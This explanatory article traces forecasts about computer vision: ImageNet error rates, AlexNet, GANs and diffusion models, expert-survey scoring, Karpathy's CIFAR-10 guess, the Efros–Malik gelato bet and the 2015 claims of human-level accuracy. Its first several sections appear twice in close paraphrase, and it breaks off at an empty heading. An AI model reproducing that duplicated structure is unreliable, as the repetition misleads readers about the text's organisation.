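# Forecasts of visual recognition, image generation and video generation, and how they turned out

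## What was being forecast, and how can such a forecast be checked?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images. For most of its history, its main problem was recognition, or getting a machine to work out what a photograph contains. Since about 2014, as much attention has gone to generation, or getting a machine to produce a new picture or video, usually from a written description. Researchers, companies and amateur forecasters have predicted when machines would be able to do each, and many of those dates have passed. Whether a prediction came true often depends on how the capability was measured, so it helps to know the main measure and roughly how the systems work.

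### ImageNet and the 2012 contest

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. Its makers took the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, collected candidate pictures for each noun from search engines, and had crowd workers check them. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) reported that the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories as of August 2014. From 2010 the organisers also ran a yearly contest on a subset of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Entrants trained their systems on these and then labelled new test photographs, whose correct labels the organisers kept secret.

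Each test photograph has a single correct label, because labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. But a picture labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, so "apple" would not be a real mistake. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image and counted the image as correct if any guess matched the label. Top-5 error is the share of images where no guess matched. The measure is lenient, and it ignores much that a person would see at a glance, such as where the object is and what is happening to it.

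The winning entries of 2010 and 2011 had top-5 errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. They applied a statistical classifier to hand-designed features that described edges and textures. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that had an error of 16.4%. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%. The Toronto team also submitted a version trained with extra images that reached 15.3%, the figure in many later accounts, including AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). A year later the vast majority of entrants used the same type of network. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives 3.57% for 2015, when the first claims that machines had overtaken people appeared,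 and 2.25% for 2017, when the classification contest ended.

### How the systems work

AlexNet is a convolutional network that takes in an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. It slides a set of small filters across the grid, and each filter gives a high value wherever the patch beneath it resembles the filter's own pattern. Each filter covers the whole picture, so it can detect its pattern anywhere. The outputs form a new grid, which another layer of filters scans. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger structures such as a wheel or an ear. The last layer produces 1,000 scores, one per category. The filters start out random, and a training algorithm repeatedly compares the scores with the correct label and slightly adjusts all 60 million numbers in the network to reduce the error. The trained network works on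 pictures like the training pictures, but how well it works on other pictures has to be tested.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN, a large step in generation by neural network. A GAN has two networks, a generator that turns a list of random numbers into an image and a discriminator that estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and making the generator's images harder for it to distinguish from real ones. The paper compares the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. It proves that, under ideal conditions, the generated images end up distributed exactly like the real ones, and the discriminator outputs a probability of one half for every image. In practice, the two networks are hard to keep in balance.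 If the generator trains too long against an unchanging discriminator, it can turn many different random inputs into the same image. The first GANs produced handwritten digits, small faces and tiny colour photographs, and later GANs did best on subjects of limited variety.

The systems behind most of the well-known image generators of the 2020s work differently. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that a diffusion model could produce high-quality pictures, which to their knowledge no one had demonstrated before. Take a training photograph and blend it with random noise according to

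noisy image = √a × photograph + √(1 − a) × noise,

where *a* falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over 1,000 steps. On their schedule less than 1% of the photograph's strength is left at the end. During training, the program picks a photograph and a step at random, adds the corresponding noise, and has the network estimate what noise went in; the penalty is the squared difference between estimate and truth. To generate, the program starts from pure noise and runs the steps in reverse, removing a little of the estimated noise each time. The picture emerges coarse structure first and detail later, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*.

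Diffusion models are slow because one picture needs many passes through the network. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, cited a figure of about five days to make 50,000 samples on one high-end graphics processor, or nearly nine seconds each. Much of that computation goes into detail that no viewer would notice. To reduce it, they compressed images first, ran the diffusion process on the compressed version, and expanded the result in a single pass.

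A written prompt guides the image network through cross-attention. A language network first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or word fragment. At each denoising step, the image network computes how much weight to give each vector in every region of the unfinished picture. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) plots these weights as maps for Google's generator Imagen, with separate maps for words such as "bear" and "bird" in one prompt.

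## What was being forecast, and how can such a forecast be checked?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images. For most of its history, its main problem was recognition, which means identifying what a photograph contains. Since about 2014, generation, which means producing a new picture or video, usually from a written description, has drawn as much attention. Researchers, companies and amateur forecasters have predicted when machines would reach certain abilities in both, and many of the predicted dates have now passed. Whether a prediction came true often depends on how the ability was measured.

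### ImageNet and the 2012 contest

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. Its makers started from the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, collected candidate pictures for each noun from search engines, and had crowd workers check them. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, reported that it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings as of August 2014. From 2010 the organisers also ran a yearly contest on a subset of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Entrants trained their systems on these and then labelled new test photographs whose correct labels the organisers withheld.

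Each test photograph has a single correct label, because labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. But a picture labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and a system that answers "apple" has made no real mistake. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image and counted the image as correct if any guess matched the label. Top-5 error is the share of images for which no guess matches. The measure is lenient, and it ignores much that a person would see at a glance, such as where the object is and what is happening to it.

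The winning entries of 2010 and 2011 had top-5 errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. They applied a statistical classifier to features that engineers had designed by hand to describe edges and textures. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that had an error of 16.4%. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. The Toronto team also submitted a version trained with extra images that reached 15.3%, the figure in many later accounts, including AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). In 2013 the vast majority of entrants used networks of the same type, and the winning error fell to 11.7%. It fell to 6.7% in 2014. A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), gives 3.57% for 2015, when the first claims appeared that machines had overtaken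 people, and 2.25% for 2017, when the classification contest ended.

### How the systems work

AlexNet is a convolutional network that takes in an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. It slides a set of small filters across the grid, and each filter gives a high value wherever the patch beneath it resembles the filter's own pattern. Each filter covers the whole picture, so it can detect its pattern anywhere. The outputs form a new grid, which another layer of filters scans in turn. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger structures such as a wheel or an ear. The last layer produces 1,000 scores, one per category. The filters start out random, and a training algorithm repeatedly compares the scores with the correct label and slightly adjusts all 60 million numbers in the network to reduce the error. The trained network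 maps pixels to labels and works on pictures like the training pictures, but its accuracy on other pictures has to be tested.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to generate images by training two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and making the generator's images harder to tell from real ones. The paper compares the two networks to counterfeiters and police. Under ideal conditions, the generated images end up distributed exactly like the real ones, and the discriminator outputs a probability of one half for every image. In practice, if the generator trains too long while the discriminator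 stays fixed, the generator can produce the same picture from many different random inputs. The first GANs produced handwritten digits, small faces and tiny colour photographs.

Most of the well-known image generators of the early 2020s use diffusion instead. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that a diffusion model could produce high-quality pictures, which to their knowledge no one had demonstrated before. Take a training photograph and blend it with random noise according to

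noisy image = √a × photograph + √(1 − a) × noise,

where *a* falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over 1,000 steps. On their schedule less than 1% of the photograph's strength is left at the end. During training, the program picks a photograph and a step at random, adds the corresponding noise, and has the network estimate what noise went in; the penalty is the squared difference between estimate and truth. To generate, the program starts from pure noise and runs the steps in reverse, removing a little of the estimated noise each time. The picture emerges with its coarse structure first and its detail later, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*.

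Diffusion models are slow because each picture needs many passes through the network. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) cited about five days to make 50,000 samples on a single high-end graphics processor, or nearly nine seconds each. Much of that computation goes into detail that no viewer would notice. They therefore compressed images first, ran diffusion on the compressed version, and expanded the result in a single pass. They thought diffusion was worth speeding up partly because GANs had mostly succeeded on data of limited variety.

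A written prompt guides the image network through a mechanism called cross-attention, which Rombach's team built into their model. A language network first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or word fragment. At each denoising step, the image network computes how much weight to give each vector in each region of the unfinished picture. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) plots these weights for Google's generator Imagen as maps of where each word affects the picture, with separate maps for "bear" and "bird" in a single image.

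Guidance strengthens the prompt's pull. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, had one network make two noise estimates at every step, one with the condition and one without it, and combined them as

(1 + w) × estimate with condition − w × estimate without.

This overshoots toward the condition. A larger *w* gives better individual images but less variety among them. The experiments used ImageNet category labels as the condition, and text-to-image systems then applied the same method to prompts. The procedure never checks the finished image against the prompt, so a generator can produce an attractive image that gets the request wrong.

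*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists video among the applications of diffusion. Video is harder to generate than single images because the frames have to match one another. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 240 pictures. If a program generated each one separately from the prompt "a dog on a beach", each might be a good picture, but the dog would be different in every frame. The model has to keep the coat, shadows and shoreline consistent while the dog moves, and if the dog passes behind a rock, the same dog should come out. A common approach is to denoise many frames together, with connections between them, which takes more computation for longer clips. This is probably part of why OpenAI's video generator Sora (2024) came three years after its image generator DALL-E (2021).

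### Who makes the forecasts

Surveys of researchers come closest to recording what a field believed at a given date. In the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, machine-learning researchers estimated how many years it would take for each of 32 narrow tasks to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The answers are sensitive to wording. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) reports that when respondents were asked how long it would be until AI had an even chance of being able to write a top-forty hit, their median answer was 10 years. When the question was how likely this would be in 10 years, the median answer was 27.5%. Consistent answers would have put it at 50%. The effect of wording can therefore be as large as the changes in opinion that a survey is meant to measure.

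A public bet has far fewer participants and usually much clearer terms. The odds are also some evidence of what the bettors believe, since someone who risks $100 to win $50 profits on average only if the chance of winning is above two thirds. But that evidence covers just two people, who found each other because they disagreed, and a bettor may be willing to lose a small stake for the publicity.

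Prediction markets and forecasting platforms pool many people's views. In a market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities directly and combine them. Both keep dated records, which show how far opinion moved when a new system appeared. However, a few traders can set the price in a market with little trading. People also often think of a question only after the capability is in the news, so these sources are weakest on the surprises that matter most here.

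The remaining forecasts are informal claims, such as remarks in interviews, lines in paper introductions and company launch announcements. They seldom include a probability and often lack a date. Companies also have products to sell, which may bias their claims. People remember the striking hits and embarrassing misses and forget the rest, so a collection of such quotations is weak evidence of what most experts thought. It can show that a particular well-informed person held a particular view, which is sometimes enough to refute the claim that nobody expected a development.

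### How to score them

Scoring a forecast starts with its resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the event happened. Small differences in them can change the result. Suppose someone had forecast in 2011 that a contest entry would get below 16% top-5 error the following year. AlexNet got 15.3% with extra training data and 16.4% without it, so the forecast is true only if the criteria allow extra data. "As good as a human" is a much looser criterion, since it doesn't specify which images, which humans or how much practice they get.

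Many forecasts give a median date, by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. One event happening early does not refute such a forecast, because half of all events should happen before their median dates. If nearly all the events on a long list came early, that would be evidence that the dates were too late. In survey reports, the headline figure is usually the median of the respondents' 50% dates, which doesn't show how widely they disagreed.

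A forecast that gives a probability and a cut-off date can be checked with a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because even a well-calibrated forecaster, whose 70% forecasts come true exactly 70% of the time, will score 0.49 on three in ten of them and average 0.21.

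In early 2023, about six and a half years after the 2016 survey, Levermore applied this to its 32 tasks. He set the cut-off for the forecasts a year earlier, at five and a half years, because the survey called a task feasible if a laboratory could carry it out within a further year. He judged that 10 tasks had become feasible, against the 9 or so that the experts' probabilities implied, and gave the median expert a Brier score of 0.19. Stretching or shrinking all the predicted waiting times by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27, and shuffling the dates among the tasks worsened it to 0.31. He concluded that the experts had done fairly well. A forecaster who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would become feasible, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.21. The experts did slightly better than that, even though nobody in 2016 knew the total would be 10.

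The 0.19 is also less precise than it looks. Levermore's 90% interval for the number of tasks achieved ran from 7 to 15, so the outcomes were partly a matter of judgement. And because the survey gave only three points per task, he rounded down. A task with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten counted as 10% at the cut-off, although the respondents presumably meant a higher probability.

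### Three thresholds

"Computers will generate realistic video by 2025" can mean that one good clip exists, that a system produces good clips reliably, or that many people use such a system. These milestones can be years apart, and forecasters often do not say which they mean.

A single successful example is the easiest standard to meet and to overrate. A generator that succeeds on one attempt in twenty has a 92% chance of producing at least one success in fifty attempts, so it matters how the examples in a demonstration were chosen. Goodfellow and colleagues stated that their sample images were "fair random draws, not cherry-picked". A launch video without such a statement is evidence only that the system can sometimes produce such results.

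Checking a forecast of reliability requires a test on many cases that the developer did not choose, and a standard for how many failures are acceptable in a given use. An error rate of 2.25% on ImageNet is about one photograph in 44, which is fine for sorting holiday pictures but could be intolerable in a vehicle. Wide use also depends on price, speed, law and habit, so a forecast about adoption can be wrong even when the forecast about the technology was right.

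The 2016 survey used an earlier threshold than any of these. It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. Levermore could check only what laboratories had publicly done. His count of 10 is probably low, because a task can be feasible for years without anyone attempting it.

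## How fast did researchers expect image recognition to improve?

Around 2010, researchers had some reason to expect slow progress. Parikh and Zitnick (2010) compared people with machines on several collections of test images. Machines came close to people on contrived collections such as Caltech-6, but people did far better on newer, more realistic ones, including PASCAL VOC, the standard test of finding objects in ordinary photographs. A high score on an easy collection was therefore weak evidence of how well a machine would do on harder ones. A year later Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student in computer vision, made one of the few numerical forecasts that survive from the period.

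### Karpathy's guess about CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 photographs, each only 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as bird, cat and dog. Systems are trained on 50,000 of them and tested on the other 10,000. In 2011 the best system, by Adam Coates and colleagues, put about 80% of the test images in the right class. It grouped similar small patches of the training images into 4,000 clusters, then described each image by the clusters its patches resembled.

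To find out how well a person would do on CIFAR-10, Karpathy wrote a program that showed him one image at a time and recorded his guess. He got about 94% of 400 images right, and wrote in *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011) that some of the images he got wrong were "really unfair". Given the margin of error for a sample of 400, his true accuracy was probably between 92% and 96%.

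He then guessed that it would be hard to get machines above 80%, and that improvements might be possible up to about 85–90%. His main reason was a shortage of examples. The "bird" class alone contains many species, at every angle and magnification, and sometimes only part of the animal is in the picture. After looking up the training images nearest to given test images, he concluded that the training set was too small to cover everything in the test set. In 2015 he added a note that the prediction was "way off", because the best systems had reached 95%.

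Karpathy expected the machines' error rate to fall from 20% to 10% at best, but it reached 5% within four years. The training set still had 50,000 images, so the shortage of examples limited progress much less than he had thought. Convolutional networks learned more from the same images. He had allowed for this, writing that his range depended on how wrong he was about the training data. Because he gave no date, accuracy above his range could refute the forecast, but no result could confirm it.

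The 95% result is weak evidence that machines had overtaken Karpathy, because the one-point difference is within the margin of error of his own score. Later systems clearly beat him by passing 99%, which means they got fewer than 100 of the 10,000 test images wrong. With so few errors left, CIFAR-10 can measure little further progress.

### Extrapolating the ImageNet error

Researchers mostly did not write down forecasts for the ImageNet contest, so the table below uses two simple extrapolations instead. The straight-line version assumes that the winning error keeps falling by the same number of percentage points each year, and the constant-rate version assumes that it keeps falling by the same proportion. The 2011 forecasts use the results of 2010 and 2011, and the 2013 forecasts use the average change from 2010 to 2013. The actual errors up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and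 are for entries that used only the contest's own training data. The rounded figure for 2016 comes from *Where have we been?* (Fei-Fei and Deng, 2017), a retrospective by two of ImageNet's creators, and the figures for 2015 and 2017 are the textbook ones from the previous section.

| Contest | Winning top-5 error (%) | Straight line, made in 2011 | Constant rate, made in 2011 | Straight line, made in 2013 | Constant rate, made in 2013 |
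|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 | | | | |
| 2011 | 25.8 | | | | |
| 2012 | 16.4 | 23.4 | 23.6 | | |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 21.0 | 21.6 | | |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 18.6 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 16.2 | 18.1 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| 2016 | about 3 | 13.8 | 16.5 | below zero | 4.9 |
| 2017 | 2.25 | 11.4 | 15.1 | below zero | 3.6 |

Both of the 2011 forecasts are far too slow. The straight-line forecast reaches AlexNet's 2012 error in 2015, and its figure for 2017 is five times the actual error. The constant-rate forecast has the winning error falling to 5.1%, the error of a trained human annotator, in about 2029, but this happened in 2015.

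Two data points are a poor basis for a trend, and these two are not strictly comparable. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between the 2010 and 2011 contests, some of them, such as "New Zealand beach", because the object was hard to locate in the picture. They considered the years comparable because the dataset stayed the same size, but some of the 2.4-point fall may have come from the new categories.

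The 2012 runner-up had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the winner's a year earlier. Without the Toronto team's winning entry, the contest would have shown no progress that year, and the 2011 extrapolations would have looked too optimistic. Luck in the choice of test images cannot explain the gap between the top two entries, because the 99.9% confidence intervals are 16.0–16.8% for the winner and 25.7–26.7% for the runner-up. The older methods had stalled, and neural networks had overtaken them. To predict the 2012 result, a forecaster would have needed a view about neural networks, and could not have formed one from the earlier winning scores.

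Forecasting was much easier by 2013. A straight line through the error rates nearly matches the 2014 result but later falls below zero, which is impossible for an error rate. A constant percentage decline is still too slow, but only by about two years, since it gives 3.6% for 2017 and the winners reached that in 2015. A forecaster who used only the latest decline, from 16.4% to 11.7%, would have predicted 3.0% for 2017, which is closer to the actual result. The switch to convolutional networks also suggested that progress would be fast, as did the turnout of 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined.

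Even in 2013, an accurate forecast of this one number would not have predicted progress in recognition in general. The contest also had a task that required systems to name an object and draw a box around it. The winning error on that task fell by a factor of 1.3 between 2012 and 2014, while the error for naming alone fell by a factor of 2.4. Progress within the naming task was also uneven. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result on each category from any entry between 2012 and 2014. They found no errors in 121 categories, but accuracy was as low as 59% among the hardest, which included "velvet" and "water bottle".

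In 2017, Fei-Fei and Deng listed breakthroughs in object recognition among the outcomes they had expected from ImageNet, and the return of neural networks among the unexpected ones. This fits the pattern in the scores, but they made the list in hindsight, so it is weak evidence of what they believed in 2010.

### The gelato bet

At the contest's 2012 workshop, researchers argued about how much AlexNet's win meant. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that the central issue was whether the result would carry over to object detection on PASCAL VOC, where progress had been slow since 2010. The PASCAL VOC task is to find every object of 20 kinds in a photograph and draw a box around each. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and the area it shares with the true box is at least half the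 total area the two boxes cover. For each kind of object, a detector's boxes are ranked by confidence, and its score depends on how many false ones it produces as it finds more of the real objects. The average score over the 20 kinds is called mean average precision, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

Girshick and colleagues showed that the result carried over. Their system, R-CNN, picks out about 2,000 regions of a photograph that might contain an object, stretches or squeezes each to a fixed size, and runs it through a network of AlexNet's design. A classifier for each kind of object then scores the region, and the system discards regions that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one. R-CNN scored 53.7% on the 2010 edition of PASCAL VOC, where the top system on the leaderboard had 40.4%.

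PASCAL VOC has only a few thousand training photographs, too few for a network with tens of millions of adjustable numbers. Girshick's team therefore first trained the network on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs, a step called pre-training, and then trained it further on PASCAL. Alexei Efros, a vision researcher at Berkeley, was surprised that this worked, because the two sets of labels were so different. He wondered whether the benefit came from the labels or just from training on more pictures.

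On 23 September 2014, Efros made a bet with his colleague Jitendra Malik, one of R-CNN's designers. Malik would buy Efros a gelato if, by 23 September 2015, some method matched or beat R-CNN on PASCAL VOC detection without any extra human annotations for pre-training. PASCAL's own labels were allowed. Efros (2023) gives these terms in a talk about the bet, *“The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!” (almost) 10 Years Later*.

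Efros lost, though he came fairly close. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) tried to replace the labels with a task that a program can generate from the photographs themselves, an approach called self-supervised learning. The program cuts two neighbouring patches out of a photograph, and the network has to predict which of eight positions the second occupies relative to the first. They reasoned that a network can do this well only if it has learned what objects look like, for instance that a cat's ears are above its eyes. But the network could also use clues unrelated to the objects. Some camera lenses shift one colour slightly towards the centre of the image, which gave away a patch's position, so the team had to alter the colours.

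On the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, the team's own network, of roughly AlexNet's type, scored 39.8% without pre-training and 46.3% after pre-training on the puzzle. A larger network reached 53.0% in a preliminary run. R-CNN scored 54.2%, or 58.5% with an extra step that adjusts the boxes. Efros's account of the bet's terms doesn't specify which version he had to beat, but he fell short of both. The paper's acknowledgements thank Malik "for putting gelato on the line".

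### When did learning without labels catch up?

The bet's literal condition was met soon after the deadline. In the revised version of *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, which uses a better way of scaling the network's weights, the larger network scores 61.7%, above both R-CNN figures. The bet did not require the challenger to use a network of the same size. But the comparison favors the patch puzzle, because the same larger network scored 68.6% after pre-training with ImageNet's labels. Smaller networks trained without labels still scored below R-CNN. *Context Encoders* (2016), which trained a network to fill in missing parts of pictures, reported 44.5% for its own method and 46.6% for the patch puzzle.

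The revised results also help answer Efros's original question. Without pre-training on outside images, the larger network scored 42.4%. Unlabelled pictures added 19 points and labels added another 7, so the pictures alone supplied nearly three quarters of the gain. In the smaller network they supplied about half. So Efros was partly right about why pre-training helped, even though he lost. The unlabelled pictures came from ImageNet, whose makers had selected them to show particular objects, but this selection does not seem to explain much of the benefit. With two million random Flickr photographs instead, the original smaller network scored 44.2%, only a little lower than with the ImageNet pictures.

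A stricter version of the bet would require pre-training without labels to beat pre-training with them when both sides have equally good networks. Researchers didn't achieve that until 2019. *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) found the two about level on the 2007 test. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) reported 76.6% without ImageNet labels and 74.7% with them, using the best network for each side, and described this as one of the first results of its kind. *Self-Supervised Learning of Pretext-Invariant Representations* (2019) used the same network design on both sides and found that self-supervision did better on the measures that require more accurate boxes. The approach has kept improving. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) reports that the self-supervised model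 DINOv2 beats OpenCLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text, on most benchmarks.

### Two errors in opposite directions

Karpathy was too pessimistic about accuracy. He thought 50,000 labelled pictures were too few to get far beyond 80%, but better networks did so within four years. Efros was too optimistic about how soon machines could do without labels. He thought a substitute for more than a million labels could be found within a year, but on the stricter reading it took about five. Both underestimated how useful labelled data would be, at least in the short run.

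The bet is weak evidence of what researchers in general expected, since Malik took the other side and was right. The stake was also only a gelato, so Efros may have thought his chances were well below even and made the bet for fun or to get people to work on the problem. He says in his talk that the first four papers on self-supervised learning appeared at a major vision conference in 2015, and one of them was his own.

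Very few dated forecasts about image recognition survive from these years. The gelato bet has a deadline, a named test and a score to beat, although it leaves some details open. Karpathy's guess has a number but no date. Any forecasts made during the argument at the 2012 workshop could have been checked about a year later, when R-CNN settled the question, but Girshick and colleagues record only what the dispute was about, not who expected what. The survey in which researchers put dates on 32 tasks came in 2016, when the ImageNet error was already below 4%.

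## Did machines surpass humans at ImageNet classification in 2015?

By the contest's own scoring, machines surpassed humans in 2015, though the first claim came some months too early. In February, a Microsoft team reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, just under the 5.1% of the one trained person whose score served as the human benchmark. That gap was much too small to show which was better. By December, another Microsoft network had reached 3.57%, clearly better than that person's score. Later researchers tested more people and corrected the labels. Their evidence suggests that machines matched humans overall around 2020, but that people were still better at recognizing everyday objects.

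### The claims of 2015

In January a team at the Chinese search company Baidu reported an error of 5.98%. GoogLeNet, Google's winning entry of 2014, had an error of 6.66%, so Baidu had closed a little under half of the remaining gap to the human score. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) describes the team's purpose-built supercomputer, which had 144 graphics processors. The team also enlarged the training set with altered copies of the contest photographs, some tinted, some darkened at the edges and some warped to imitate lens distortion.

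Microsoft's paper, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), followed in February. Units in most networks of the time replaced negative numbers with zero, but Microsoft's multiplied them by a factor learned during training. This change contributed little to the record, since it lowered the error on one of the team's networks only from 6.51% to 6.28%. Wider layers and better starting values for the filters also helped. The final system had an error of 4.94%, and the team wrote that, to their knowledge, it was the first to surpass human-level performance on this test.

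Google's result came within days. *Batch Normalization* (2015) described a method that rescales the numbers inside a network during training to keep their average and spread standard. With this method, one of Google's networks reached the same accuracy in one-fourteenth as many training steps. The full system had an error of 4.82%, and this paper, too, claimed that its system exceeded the estimated accuracy of human raters.

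In May Baidu revised its paper to claim a 4.58% error rate and, this time, better-than-human performance. According to a public notice of 2 June, the Baidu team had submitted results to the contest's test server far more often than usual. The server kept the test labels secret but returned a score for each submission. A team can gradually fit its system to the test by submitting results after each change of settings and keeping the changes that improve the score.

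With 100,000 test images, chance alone moves an error rate near 4.6% by about 0.07 percentage points. If a team submitted 100 equally good systems whose errors were independent, the luckiest would look about 0.17 points better than it was. Variants of one system make mostly the same errors, which shrinks this effect. However, using each score to guide the next version can enlarge it. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.24 points, so the extra submissions might explain a good part of it. The claims by Microsoft and Google do not depend on Baidu's result.

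All three teams got their best scores by averaging the outputs of six networks. Their best single networks had errors of 5.71% (Microsoft), 5.82% (Google) and 5.40% (Baidu), so no single network had yet beaten the human score. Microsoft's ResNet beat that score in December 2015 with an error of 4.49%, and AI Impacts uses that figure to date when machines passed a trained person.

### One annotator and 1,500 photographs

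The human score came from Russakovsky and colleagues, the contest's organisers, who tested two people in 2014. One was Karpathy, who also wrote the labelling program. The program showed a test photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and the annotator picked five categories. Similar categories were grouped together, and the annotator could search the list by typing. An image took about a minute on average, but a picture of a dog, bird or monkey could take several.

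People do badly at ImageNet classification without practice, mainly because they don't know which categories exist. When AI Impacts had five untrained people try Karpathy's program with no time limit, their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. Karpathy practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 76 (5.1%) wrong. GoogLeNet got 102 (6.8%) of the same images wrong, which is very close to its error rate on the full test set, so the sample was probably not unusually hard.

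The second annotator practised on only 100 images and had an error rate of 12.0% on 258 test images, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Almost half of the annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category. If the organisers had published only this second score, machines would have reached "human level" in 2013, when the winning error rate was 11.7%.

Russakovsky and colleagues also sorted the errors by cause. The main ones were:

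| Cause of error | Human (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Unaware that the category existed | 18 | does not apply |
| Too few example pictures on screen | 4 | does not apply |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
| Very small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Colour or contrast filter on the photograph | 0 | 13 |
| Toy, statue, drawing or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

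Most of Karpathy's errors came from not knowing the names of categories. ImageNet has more than 120 categories of dog, and GoogLeNet had trained on about 1,200 labelled photographs per category. If Karpathy had known every breed and remembered every category, he would have made 30 errors, or 2.0%. Without its errors on small, filtered and abstract objects, GoogLeNet's error rate would have been 4.1%. The contest therefore gave a lot of weight to specialist vocabulary, where a network has an advantage, and fairly little to pictures that are easy for people but were hard for GoogLeNet.

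Two estimates of what people could do are more optimistic. Both annotators labelled 204 of the images, and at least one of them was right on all but five, an error of 2.4% compared with GoogLeNet's 4.9%. This is too generous to the humans, because it gives the pair up to ten guesses and assumes that they would always know whose answer to trust. Karpathy guessed that an ideal group of experts who made no careless mistakes would have an error of about 3%, but nobody has assembled such a group.

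### Was 4.94% better than 5.1%?

Karpathy's 5.1% error rate is an estimate from a sample of 1,500 images. Its standard error is √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or about 0.57 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4.0% to 6.2%. Microsoft's 4.94% and Google's 4.82% are both well inside that interval, and Microsoft's lead of 0.16 points was less than a third of the standard error. Karpathy would have had to label 6,000 images to halve the standard error, which would have taken about 100 hours at his pace.

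The evidence for his lead over GoogLeNet the year before was much stronger. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated a 2.2% probability of a lead that large if the two were equally good, but their test did not account for both having labelled the same images. A more sensitive test uses only the 118 images that exactly one of them got right. The human was right on 72 of these, and if the two were equally good, he would do at least that well only about 1% of the time. Microsoft compared its score on the full test set with the human score on the sample, so the same test cannot be done from its paper.

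ResNet's 3.57% error rate, reported in December, is below the whole interval. If we accept the contest's scoring and take Karpathy as the human standard, machines therefore surpassed humans at the end of 2015. But the interval only accounts for chance in which images were chosen, not for how well another person would have done after the same practice. The gap between the two annotators suggests that differences between people matter more.

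### New photographs and more people

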